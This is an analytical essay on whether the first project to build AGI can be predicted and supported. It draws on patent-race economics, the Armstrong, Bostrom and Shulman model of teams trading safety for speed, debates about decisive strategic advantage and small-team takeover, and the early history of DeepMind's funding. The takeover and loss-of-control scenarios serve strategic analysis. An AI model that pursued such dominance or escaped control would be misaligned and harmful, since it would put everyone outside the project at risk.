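# Can the winner of the race to AGI be picked in advance?

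## What picking the winner would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Several companies are trying to build it. Some people who worry about how that could go wrong have tried to predict which company would get there first and to support it with money, staff, advice or public backing. They reason that if one organisation is going to build AGI before the rest, careful people should help shape how it does so. Whether anyone can make that bet well depends partly on what "winning" means, and people use the word to mean quite different things.

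Some definitions of AGI are stricter than others. OpenAI defines it as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Kagi News, *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate*, 2026). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines it as a system that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. A system could plausibly meet the first definition years before it met the second. One company could therefore claim to have reached AGI while critics using a stricter definition held that nobody was close.

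The frontier is the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time. Outsiders judge it mostly by test scores, and different tests rank different models first. In late November 2026, a model from Anthropic had the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many benchmarks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*; a Google model came first in the blind user votes that IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported; and an OpenAI model led on the 206 professional tasks that Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) described in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. The frontier also includes unreleased models, which may be some way ahead of the products outsiders see. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, reads from OpenAI's chart that an unreleased model scores about 0.73 on log-perplexity,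 a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, against about 0.76 for the best model the company sells (lower is better). Each company measures this on its own data, so the scores can't be compared across companies.

A project here is an organisation, or a unit within one, that is trying to build AGI. At the end of 2026 only a handful are in contention. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new flagship models within ten days in November, according to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The other contenders are Meta, Elon Musk's xAI (SpaceXAI in some rankings) and a group of Chinese developers that includes Moonshot AI, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Tom's Hardware puts the Chinese group as much as nine months behind. The list could still grow, because the agreement that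 Microsoft (2025) announced with OpenAI now allows Microsoft, long OpenAI's largest backer, to pursue AGI alone or with others.

### Three ways to win

Winning could mean being the first to announce AGI, the first to build it, or the first to gain a lasting lead. It could also mean commercial success. As International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* points out, none of the four companies in its title has defined "winning" in a filing, and a benchmark lead is different from revenue or a product that businesses run. Commercial success matters here mainly because it pays for research.

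OpenAI's autumn of 2026 shows that a company can win in one sense without winning in others. On 3 September it released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, left users to decide for themselves, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". If that counts as the first announcement of AGI by a leading company, OpenAI has won in that sense.

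By the definition at the top of this section, OpenAI had probably not built AGI. In November, Hong (2026) tested Astra's successor and five other models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research institute where she works, and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the institute's standard for an employee. One institute's tasks are a narrow sample, and a model could fail at them while outdoing people at plenty of other jobs, but research and analysis are part of "nearly all intellectual work". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* noted that the launch left out one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work, which is awkward because OpenAI defines AGI by such work.

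Astra barely had a lead, let alone a lasting one. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On Epoch's index it led 166 to 164 overall but was three points behind on software engineering, as Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Ten weeks later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that "the frontier changed hands again", this time between Anthropic and Google. Even if Brockman was right about Astra, OpenAI would have built AGI in the same week that a rival released a model about as good.

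From here on, "winner" means the first project to build AGI, unless otherwise stated. A safety-minded backer cares who builds AGI first mostly because being first might bring a lasting lead.

### Why it might matter who wins

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme version of such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological or other advantage large enough for its holder to dominate the world. If the first AGI project gets one, a great deal for everyone depends on how careful that organisation is, what its goals are and whom it answers to. A little influence over it, bought early, could be worth more than almost anything else a funder might buy. If the first project gets no such advantage, being first looks more like being first to market, and the character of the runners-up matters nearly as much as the winner's.

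In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion hosted by KatjaGrace (2014), readers of Bostrom's book debated whether a company could get that far ahead. One participant offered the Manhattan Project as an example, suggesting that the United States might have been able to dominate the world with its first few atom bombs and quick resupply. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry, and would hardly have collapsed after losing a few cities. The remark most relevant to companies came from KatjaGrace, who said that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group inside the project would have found it hard to take that power for itself.

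In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave rough numbers for a team with a budget of a billion dollars. If it became 10,000 times more productive, it would have the equivalent of ten trillion dollars, still a modest fraction of world output. If it became 1,000 times more productive, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to start seizing other people's. But if the ability to do AI research went very quickly from a small part of the world's resources to the largest part, a company with 0.01 per cent of those resources might hold 90 per cent before anyone reacted. He thought this was not too likely, and without rapid change he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

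The starting point is much higher than it was in 2014. Parekh puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $81 billion, which would have to grow about 120-fold to reach ten trillion. Revenue isn't money in reserve, and the world economy has grown too, so this shows only that the gap has narrowed a lot. It also strengthens Christiano's point about seizure, since a company that large is hard for governments to overlook.

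### The doubt that there is a race at all

A race needs a finish line, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that there is no such thing as a "GDP race", because no level of GDP counts as winning. A decisive strategic advantage would be the finish line in a race to AGI, but they doubt that any single step in capability brings one. If the levels of AI capability are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, people who want to race seem to imagine some level N at which AI overpowers everyone still at level N−1. A decisive advantage may instead require a large lead, such as being at level 30 while rivals are at level 15.

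Leads that long look hard to get. Rivals can train their own models on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. States can steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would hold off a determined state. States could also sabotage or bomb data centres. And a project that races ahead may lose control of its own systems, in which case no group of humans holds the advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that none of this is conclusive, since security could improve and AI could speed up its own development. Tom's Hardware has since reported that tighter defences against distillation and tighter limits on renting chips may lengthen the Chinese projects' lag to nine months, from between three and six. Even a nine-month lead would be far smaller than the gap between level 15 and level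 30.

Under the agreement Microsoft announced in October 2025, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an expert panel verified AGI. The companies dropped that clause in April 2026 and let the payments run through 2030 regardless, according to Willison (2026), who traces the clause through their own statements. By the Astra launch, Brockman was calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in remarks that Siegler quotes. He had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment, but now thought it had come in bits and pieces, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. A vague definition makes it easier to claim to have reached AGI, but the two companies with the most money at stake in a precise definition gave up on using one, which seems like decent evidence that the finish line is hard to define.

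*Against racing to AGI* makes the bolder claim that nobody is racing yet. It defines an actor as racing when its decisions about frontier AI come mainly from the wish to reach AGI first. Its evidence is that, as of 2025, governments were putting little money into the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and many frontier models were open-weight. The paper also cites Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment supported the view that China was pursuing an AGI race.

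This argument works fairly well for states but less well for companies, and some of it is out of date. The best open-weight model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index in late November 2026, against 65 for the leader, so open-weight models are no longer at the very top. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that it wants many companies to succeed and no sole winner. Yet it also says there that its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost". If pausing puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, the company is in something very like a race, even if nobody can say where it ends. For a backer, then, being "first" may mean being ahead during some critical period of months or years.

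### What a backer would need

A safety-focused organisation is a funder, institute or company whose stated main aims include preventing a catastrophe from advanced AI. Its bet on a winner can do good only if four conditions hold.

1. It identifies the likely winner early enough for its help to matter.
2. It gains influence over that project.
3. It keeps that influence until the project makes the decisions that count.
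4. Its help does not make the race more dangerous.

These four conditions are the test for each of the cases that follow, beginning with DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Help makes the most difference when a project is small and its prospects are hardest to judge. The field is much narrower now than it was in 2010, so picking the winner should be easier. But Parekh gives a market value of about $1.2 trillion for Anthropic and $1.25 trillion for OpenAI at its last private funding round. A gift of $100 million, enormous by the standards of charity, is less than 0.01% of either.

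Influence can also weaken over time. Microsoft, though not a safety-focused backer, had money, lawyers and a detailed contract, yet the terms of its partnership with OpenAI changed twice in six months. According to the text Willison quotes, the second change made Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology non-exclusive. Microsoft received concessions in return, including an end to its revenue-share payments to OpenAI. A donor with only an informal understanding and nothing left to trade would be in a much weaker position.

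The payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use show the worry about danger most clearly. In the version that favours racing, two actors who both hold back get 3 each; one who races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0; if both race, they get 2 each. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does. They cut the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1, because haste raises the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the lone racer may not achieve domination. (Only the order of the numbers matters.) Now racing gains nothing against a rival who holds back, though it still beats holding back against one who races, 1 to 0. The better choice therefore depends on what each side expects the other to do, and they also claim that racing makes the other side more likely to race. A backer who speeds up one project may therefore lead rivals to expect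 a race.

A serious reply is that if rivals will press on whatever happens, it seems better to have a careful project in front than a careless one. Safety research may also need frontier models, both to study and to use as research assistants, so holding back might slow it. *Against racing to AGI* denies that anyone faces an opponent who is certain to race no matter what, and it takes no position on whether to race against one.

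A backer must pick the right project, gain influence over it and keep that influence, so the chances of succeeding at each step multiply. If the chances were, say, 40, 50 and 50 per cent, the backer would end up with useful influence over the winner one time in ten. Any harm from speeding up the race doesn't depend on these steps succeeding, and funding a losing project can cause it just as easily.

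## How a lead turns into a chance of finishing first

The 40 per cent chance of picking the right project in the last example was invented. What would the real chance be for someone who knew exactly which project was ahead today? Economists have studied a similar question about firms racing for a patent since the 1970s, and the answer depends a lot on how much past work counts towards winning.

### A race without memory

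The simplest model comes from Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*. Each firm pays for research, which gives it a hazard rate: its chance per unit of time of making the discovery, given that it has not made it yet. The rate stays constant until somebody succeeds. A firm's chance of finishing first is then its own hazard rate divided by the sum of all the hazard rates:

P(i finishes first) = hᵢ / (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

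Suppose a leader works twice as fast as each of four rivals. If each rival's rate is 1, the leader's is 2 and the total is 6, so the leader finishes first with probability 2/6, or 33 per cent. Each rival has only a 17 per cent chance, which makes the leader the most likely winner, but two times out of three one of the rivals finishes first.

A backer who doubled the leader's rate from 2 to 4 would raise its chance of finishing first to 4/8, or 50 per cent. But the sum of the rates would also rise, from 6 to 8, so the discovery would come sooner. If each rival had a hazard rate of 10 per cent a year, the expected wait would fall from 20 months to 15. In this model, speeding up one project to make it likelier to win also brings AGI closer, unless the rivals slow down in response.

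Whether they would slow down depends on how they pay for research. In Loury's model, firms pay up front, and each spends less as the number of rivals grows. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, changed only this assumption, adding a running cost that firms pay until somebody wins. With that change, each firm spends more as the number of rivals grows. In both models, more firms means an earlier discovery. AI companies commit money to data centres in advance and pay staff and electricity bills as they go, so it isn't obvious which model fits them better.

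These models are memoryless, so a firm with ten years of research behind it has the same chance of finishing next month as a newcomer spending the same amount. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, object that this is not really a race, because nobody can pull ahead.

### Lead against noise

Now let past progress count. Take two projects, and suppose that each one's finishing date follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard deviation of s months, a measure of how far the date could plausibly fall from its average. The leader's average date is L months earlier. If the two dates are independent, the gap between them has a standard deviation of s√2, and the leader finishes first with probability

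Φ(L / (s√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a lead of 3 months and a standard deviation of 12, the leader's chance is 57 per cent, barely better than a coin toss. With the same lead and a standard deviation of 3, it is 76 per cent. What matters is the ratio of the lead to the noise, so a 12-month lead with a standard deviation of 12 also gives 76 per cent.

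The exact shape of the curve matters little. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), which models two countries deciding whether to race, uses a different curve. If neither country races, the front-runner's chance of finishing first is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its advantage in capability and σ is technological uncertainty. Values of 0.25 and 1 for Δ/σ, the same as in the two examples above, give chances of 56 and 73 per cent. As σ approaches zero, the chance approaches 100 per cent, however small the advantage.

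But the two dates are unlikely to be independent. If today's methods turn out to be inadequate, every project that relies on them will be late. A chip shortage or a stricter definition of AGI would delay them all too. If each finishing date is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to that project, the shared part cancels when one date is subtracted from the other. With a correlation of ρ between the dates, the standard deviation of the gap is s√(2(1−ρ)). When s is 12 months, raising ρ from 0 to 0.9 reduces this standard deviation from 17 months to 5.4, and raises the chance of winning with a 3-month lead from 57 to about 71 per cent.

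A forecaster could therefore have almost no idea which decade AGI will arrive in and still have a decent idea of who will build it first. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the shared part has a standard deviation of 11.4 months and each project's own part has one of 3.8 months. If the shared part's standard deviation were ten years instead, the leader's chance of finishing first would still be 71 per cent.

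However, a long wait also gives the projects more time to change places. Suppose that each project's own standard deviation of 3.8 months applies to an AGI two years away, and that each project's luck accumulates independently from month to month. If AGI were eight years away, that standard deviation would double to 7.6 months, and the leader's chance of finishing first would fall from 71 per cent to 61. Uncertainty about the date therefore leaves the leader's chance unchanged only if the extra time doesn't make upsets more likely.

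More rivals also lower the leader's chance of finishing first. With four followers 3 months behind instead of one, it falls from 71 to about 43 per cent if the dates have a correlation of 0.9, and from 57 to about 26 per cent if they are independent. A backer who could also be wrong about who is ahead, or by how much, should put the chance of picking the winner lower still. A later section estimates the size of the lead.

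### When followers give up

The estimates so far assume that projects carry on regardless of where they stand. Real competitors that fall behind might give up or try harder. If they give up, a small lead raises the chance of finishing first by far more than the bell curves suggest.

Fudenberg and colleagues show that a very small lead could decide a race. In their first example, a firm's hazard rate rises with the time it has spent on research, and no firm can work faster than another. The prize is large enough to pay for one firm's research, but not to cover the costs of two firms that both continue to the end. A one-day head start then makes the second firm quit at once.

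The argument works backwards from later in the race. If both firms kept going, the leader would eventually have enough experience to make continuing worthwhile even against a rival. It would reach that point before the second firm did, and from then on it would never leave. The second firm would then face a loss and have to stop. It can foresee this, so it never starts, even if its chance of making the discovery would have been almost as good as the leader's. Economists call this ε-preemption, after the Greek letter they use for an arbitrarily small quantity.

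The result depends on the follower having no way to get ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues model two ways it could. In one, research has two stages, and a firm that is behind may get lucky and complete the first stage before the leader. Its chance of making the final discovery then jumps, possibly by enough to make the old leader quit. This is called leapfrogging because the follower passes the leader without a period in which the two are tied. A follower that might leapfrog may stay in the race for a while, or until the end.

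The other way is secrecy, since a firm that is one step behind might catch up before the leader notices. Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 10, with the leader one research step from the finish and the follower two. Each period, a firm can take one step at a cost of 0.5 or two at a cost of 2, and it sees its rival's choice only afterwards. If the leader always took one step, the follower would take two and tie for the prize. If the leader always took two, the follower would quit, and the leader would have wasted money on the second step. Both firms therefore have to be unpredictable. The leader takes one step 40 per cent of the time, the follower quits 70 per cent of the time, and the follower ends up with a 6 per cent chance of the prize.

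A follower two steps behind quits immediately. The faster firms learn what their rivals are doing, the smaller the gap that makes a follower quit. If they could see everything their rivals did instantly, any gap would make a follower quit.

The cases in which followers quit don't seem to apply to AI companies. Followers in those cases quit because they can't cover their costs without winning, but an AI company can sell models that fall well short of AGI, in a market already large enough for more than one seller. Followers in AI also have both ways of taking the lead, because research advances partly by luck and rivals can't inspect a company's unreleased models. Quitting would seem more sensible if the cost of staying at the frontier grew faster than a follower's sales and investors stopped covering the difference.

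Followers may even try harder than leaders. In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003), a firm's hazard rate, its chance of succeeding at a given moment if it hasn't already, depends on both its current research and the knowledge it has built up from past research. That knowledge can decay, for instance when experienced staff leave. The leader's accumulated knowledge gives it a good chance of success even if it eases off, and the follower eventually works harder than the leader. Doraszelski's example is the race to sequence the human genome. After the company Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998, the public project moved its target from 2005 to 2003 and sharply increased its pace. In his account, Celera started as the underdog but still finished first, with a draft in 2000.

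He also cites several empirical studies in which firms that were behind at least sometimes tried to catch up. Earlier theories of multi-stage races mostly predicted that followers would do less research than leaders and fall further behind. A lead in AI could still grow by itself if AI systems took over the research, a separate argument covered in a later section.

### Trading safety for speed

A follower can also try to catch up by skipping precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this danger.

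In one model of the race, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the others. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

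A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, interprets μ as how hard the AI is to build relative to how hard it is to make fully safe.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own choice. They solve for it under three assumptions about what the teams know.

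Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε if the team wins, and each of the n teams wins one time in n. The expected gain and loss balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en). If that exceeds 1, the team chooses full safety.

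If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risk.

If everyone knows everything, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. The second team can overtake the leader by setting its safety just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. It would then get about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. These are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If the second team gets help and the gap narrows to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent.

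Their formulas give the following overall chances of disaster, averaged over the capabilities the teams might turn out to have:

| Teams | Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

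The top row shows the result that made the paper well known. Two teams that would run no risk of disaster if they didn't know their positions run a 42 per cent risk once they know both. A team that knows it is a close second can tell when a small cut in safety would put it in front, and the leader has to cut its own safety to stay ahead. A team that doesn't know its position has little reason to make such a cut, because it can't tell when doing so would put it in front.

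In the bottom row, however, where enmity is low and skill matters less, full knowledge is safer than knowing only one's own capability, because a leader that can see it is well ahead has less reason to skimp on safety. More teams usually raise the danger, but they lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

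The most capable team wins in all three cases. Cutting corners makes the outcome more dangerous without changing who finishes first, but every team does it because any team that refused could lose its place.

### How far to trust the result

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the case in which nobody knows anything, because teams didn't know how hard AI was or which route would lead to it. Companies now publish test scores with every release, so the field has moved part of the way towards the case in which everyone knows everything. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that rivals are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. Armstrong and colleagues mention fuzzy information as a possible refinement but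 don't model it.

A bigger problem is that the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose a level of safety only once. Real companies watch each other for years, and one may hold back for as long as it can see that the others are holding back too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that keep choosing how fast to advance while sharing a risk of disaster. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities made it harder for the firms to sustain a slower pace. That is close to the opposite of "ignorance is safer". Armstrong and colleagues partly anticipate this in a footnote warning that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Their advice about ignorance looks unreliable as a general rule, but a close rival could still push a leader into taking risks.

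Researchers also disagree about whether fear of disaster would stop the race. Fudenberg and Koh find that a high enough risk rules out racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Suicide Region" in which two players race even though they expect it to leave them worse off. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) attributes this to a catastrophe harming the leader and the follower equally, so that the loss drops out when a player compares going first with going second. This argument seems to hold when a player believes the other side will go ahead regardless. If holding back would lead the other side to hold back too, the loss no longer drops out, and a large enough risk should be a reason to stop.

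Armstrong and colleagues also assume that safety only hurts a team's chance of winning, which may be too pessimistic. In an online discussion of the paper, *ai arms race*, one commenter told Armstrong that teams may need some kinds of safety for their AI to work at all. A company will struggle to sell a product that ignores instructions. Precautions against rarer and larger failures attract fewer customers, so the trade-off between safety and winning probably remains for the failures that matter most here.

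It also matters who is harmed when something goes wrong. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race with many steps, in which a team that skips precautions moves faster but bears the risk itself, and a team that is careful half the time runs half the risk. This model suits a botched product launch but poorly describes a loss of control over a very powerful system, which would harm people outside the team too.

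Real people may not follow the equilibrium. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares human players with language models in a repeated race game. An unsafe move earns 1.4 points more than a safe one whatever the other side does, or about 13 points over an average game of nine rounds. The winner gets a prize of 100 but risks a setback that depends on how many unsafe moves it made. The human players varied more than the language models, which tended towards extreme strategies. Playing a game is very different from running a company, but the variation among players is a reason to doubt that every company would settle on the same calculated level of safety.

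For a backer, the model's most important assumption is that all the teams have the same preferences, because the reason to pick a winner is to find a project that is more careful than the rest. Suppose we add such a project and put it in the lead, with everyone's position known. The leader's safety was Δ/e, where e was the second team's enmity, because the leader had to deter that team from overtaking. A leader that cared much less about winning would still have to cut its safety to Δ/e or let a less careful team past. Its good intentions would make little difference unless it also had a large lead or a rival that didn't much mind losing.

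## DeepMind, 2010 to 2014: an early bet on a small team

The formulas above all start from a known leader, but in 2010 there wasn't one. Few groups said they were building AGI, and the people who took the idea seriously disagreed about what it would look like. Some expected a program that rewrote its own code. The economist Robin Hanson expected whole brain emulation, in which scientists scan human brains and run copies of them on computers. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought researchers would most likely work out how people make predictions and then run the same procedure on better hardware.

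### A phone call in May 2011

Karnofsky was trying to judge the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small non-profit that worked on making future AI safe. Its best-known researcher was the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In May 2011 Karnofsky phoned Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who had made a fortune from Skype and thought well of the institute. Dario Amodei, who would later co-found Anthropic, joined the call. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains an edited paraphrase of the call and the emails that followed.

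Karnofsky suspected that new tools would make SIAI's work obsolete long before anyone built AGI. Amodei suggested this could also happen if, within a few years, Google or Facebook "or someone in that area" came up with insights that changed everyone's view of intelligent systems. Tallinn doubted that such companies would produce these insights, except possibly Google, which he said was already working on AGI. He would look instead to neuroscientists and AGI startups.

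Both were discussing who might overturn the existing safety work, not who would build AGI first, and the group that has the crucial idea may not be the one that builds it. Their guesses about where important ideas would come from have held up fairly well. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, though that was six years later and Facebook produced nothing as important. Tallinn's guess about startups also held up, since DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all began as small new organisations. The guess about neuroscientists did less well, although DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, had trained as one.

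But big technology companies, startups and neuroscientists are a broad set of candidates, so it isn't very surprising that some of them succeeded. The two guesses also stopped being alternatives once Google bought DeepMind. Nobody on the call suggested that Amodei himself might later run one of the leading projects.

They disagreed more sharply about whether anyone yet knew enough to help. Tallinn put the chance of an AGI disaster killing everyone at 10 per cent or more, and compared safety work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that what looked like defusing it might be most likely to set it off. Karnofsky thought people who understood so little about the bomb should put their energy elsewhere. Tallinn thought doing nothing was much worse than starting too early.

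### How DeepMind got its money

Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a video game designer before he turned to neuroscience. He started DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, described how Hassabis found his first large investor. At a conference of AI enthusiasts in San Francisco, Hassabis approached the investor Peter Thiel, a keen chess player, and talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight. Thiel invited him home the next day, heard his pitch, and paid about $2 million for half the company. Mallaby calls this a derisory sum, but says nobody else would invest in an AI startup whose first product was clearly more than a decade away.

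Yudkowsky, now one of the people best known for warning against AGI, also helped DeepMind early on. He inspired one of its co-founders and helped connect the company with Thiel, who funded it, according to *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025).

The backers had different fears about the singularity, the point at which machines far surpass people. According to *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine history of the two companies, Thiel said in a 2009 talk that his biggest fear was that it would take too long to arrive. Tallinn feared what would happen when it arrived. He came across Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 2007, as Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* recounts, and a four-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in 2009 overcame his remaining scepticism. Tallinn sat on DeepMind's board, and his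 investment fund joined the company's second and third funding rounds, ending up with a stake of about 1 per cent.

Tallinn explained his approach in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) by saying, "I want to displace money that doesn't care." The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?* lists two aims behind his investments, which were to support the teams he thought most likely to make AI safe and to have a voice in organisations that might take too much risk. The second aim would explain investing in a company that worried him. If investors are going to fund the company anyway, a careful investor who buys shares leaves fewer for careless ones.

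That argument only works if the company has other offers. If Mallaby is right, DeepMind had none in the first round, so Thiel's money displaced nobody else's, and the company might not have existed without it. The effect of investing in the later rounds is less clear. According to *Book review*, a review of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, Thiel's partners kept asking where the product was, and he had stopped investing by late 2012. A safety-minded investor who bought shares at that stage might have kept out someone worse, or might have helped sustain an AGI project that would otherwise have slowed down. Tallinn probably did little of either, since he held only 1 per cent of the company.

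### What the sale changed

Hassabis disliked raising money, and without Thiel he had to do more of it. Google wanted to buy DeepMind. To have a second option and keep Google from pulling out, Hassabis also had dinner with Mark Zuckerberg. He tested Zuckerberg by bringing up augmented reality and 3D printing, and Zuckerberg was as thrilled about those as he was about AI. Facebook offered more money than Google, but Hassabis said no because he concluded that Zuckerberg didn't see why AI mattered more than the other technologies. Elon Musk, who had also invested in DeepMind, tried to buy it too, but Hassabis turned him down because Musk didn't have the computers.

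Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for £400 million, or about $650 million. *DeepMind and Google* estimates that early investors made a return of around 5,000 per cent.

It was a very good investment, but the sale to Google ended whatever formal influence the investors had. A shareholder with 1 per cent and a board seat can't block a sale, but he can argue with the founders and hear about plans early. After the sale, he has no shares to vote and no seat. By Mallaby's account, Google later put nearly a billion dollars a year into DeepMind's research. Tallinn couldn't have bought his way back in, since his investments in more than 100 startups came to a little over $100 million in total.

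What remained was a promise. As part of the deal Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to make sure nobody abused the technology, and Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, reported the plan as soon as news of the purchase broke. Three years later a Guardian article was still asking where the board was, under the headline *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*

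A safety board did meet at least once, at Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Musk and another investor, Reid Hoffman, heard DeepMind's plans there and then helped found OpenAI as a rival to Google. *Book review* quotes a passage from Mallaby's book in which Hassabis was angry that they had used what they heard to double-cross him. Any outside board has this problem to some extent, because people who know enough to oversee an AGI project may also be able to start one.

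In 2019, Google announced an ethics council for all its AI work and cancelled it after barely a week (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*). This council was separate from the one promised to DeepMind, so its collapse shows only that Google found outside oversight difficult more than once. More recently, a former employee wrote in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he spent months asking senior and respected people to help hold the company to its commitment against supporting killer robots, and that nearly all declined.

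DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power just before they signed the sale to Google, while several rich buyers still wanted the company. A promise made then was valuable, but it needed someone outside Google with the power to enforce it, and the investors who might have wanted that role had just sold their shares.

### Could one small team leap ahead?

How much this mattered depended on how far ahead a single team could get. In June 2011 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated that question at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an "intelligence explosion" would quickly control a much larger fraction of their world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did of theirs. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly makes itself, or its successors, more intelligent.

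Yudkowsky argued for the motion, partly on the grounds that a computer might do 2,500 years' worth of human thinking in eight hours. A team that reached human-level AI a few days before anyone else could then gain thousands of years of thought on its rivals. In the discussion of *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), one reader who took his side compared the last step to the one between chimpanzees and people, saying that our ancestors needed only a little extra mental capacity to take over the planet. If the best public AI were at the level of a chimpanzee, the reader argued, a small group might take the next step in secret.

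Hanson thought it very unlikely that one team could find a new design so powerful that it went from tiny to taking over the world within weeks. He expected progress to come from many smaller advances, which groups pick up from one another. A team that kept to itself would then miss most of what the others learned and tend to fall behind.

The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Twenty fewer people took a side the second time, so the debate may mainly have made people less sure.

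Other readers countered Hanson by pointing out that a government starts with far more resources than a startup and keeps secrets better. The United States tested an atom bomb four years before the Soviet Union did, and one reader noted that four years would be a very long lead if AI could improve itself.

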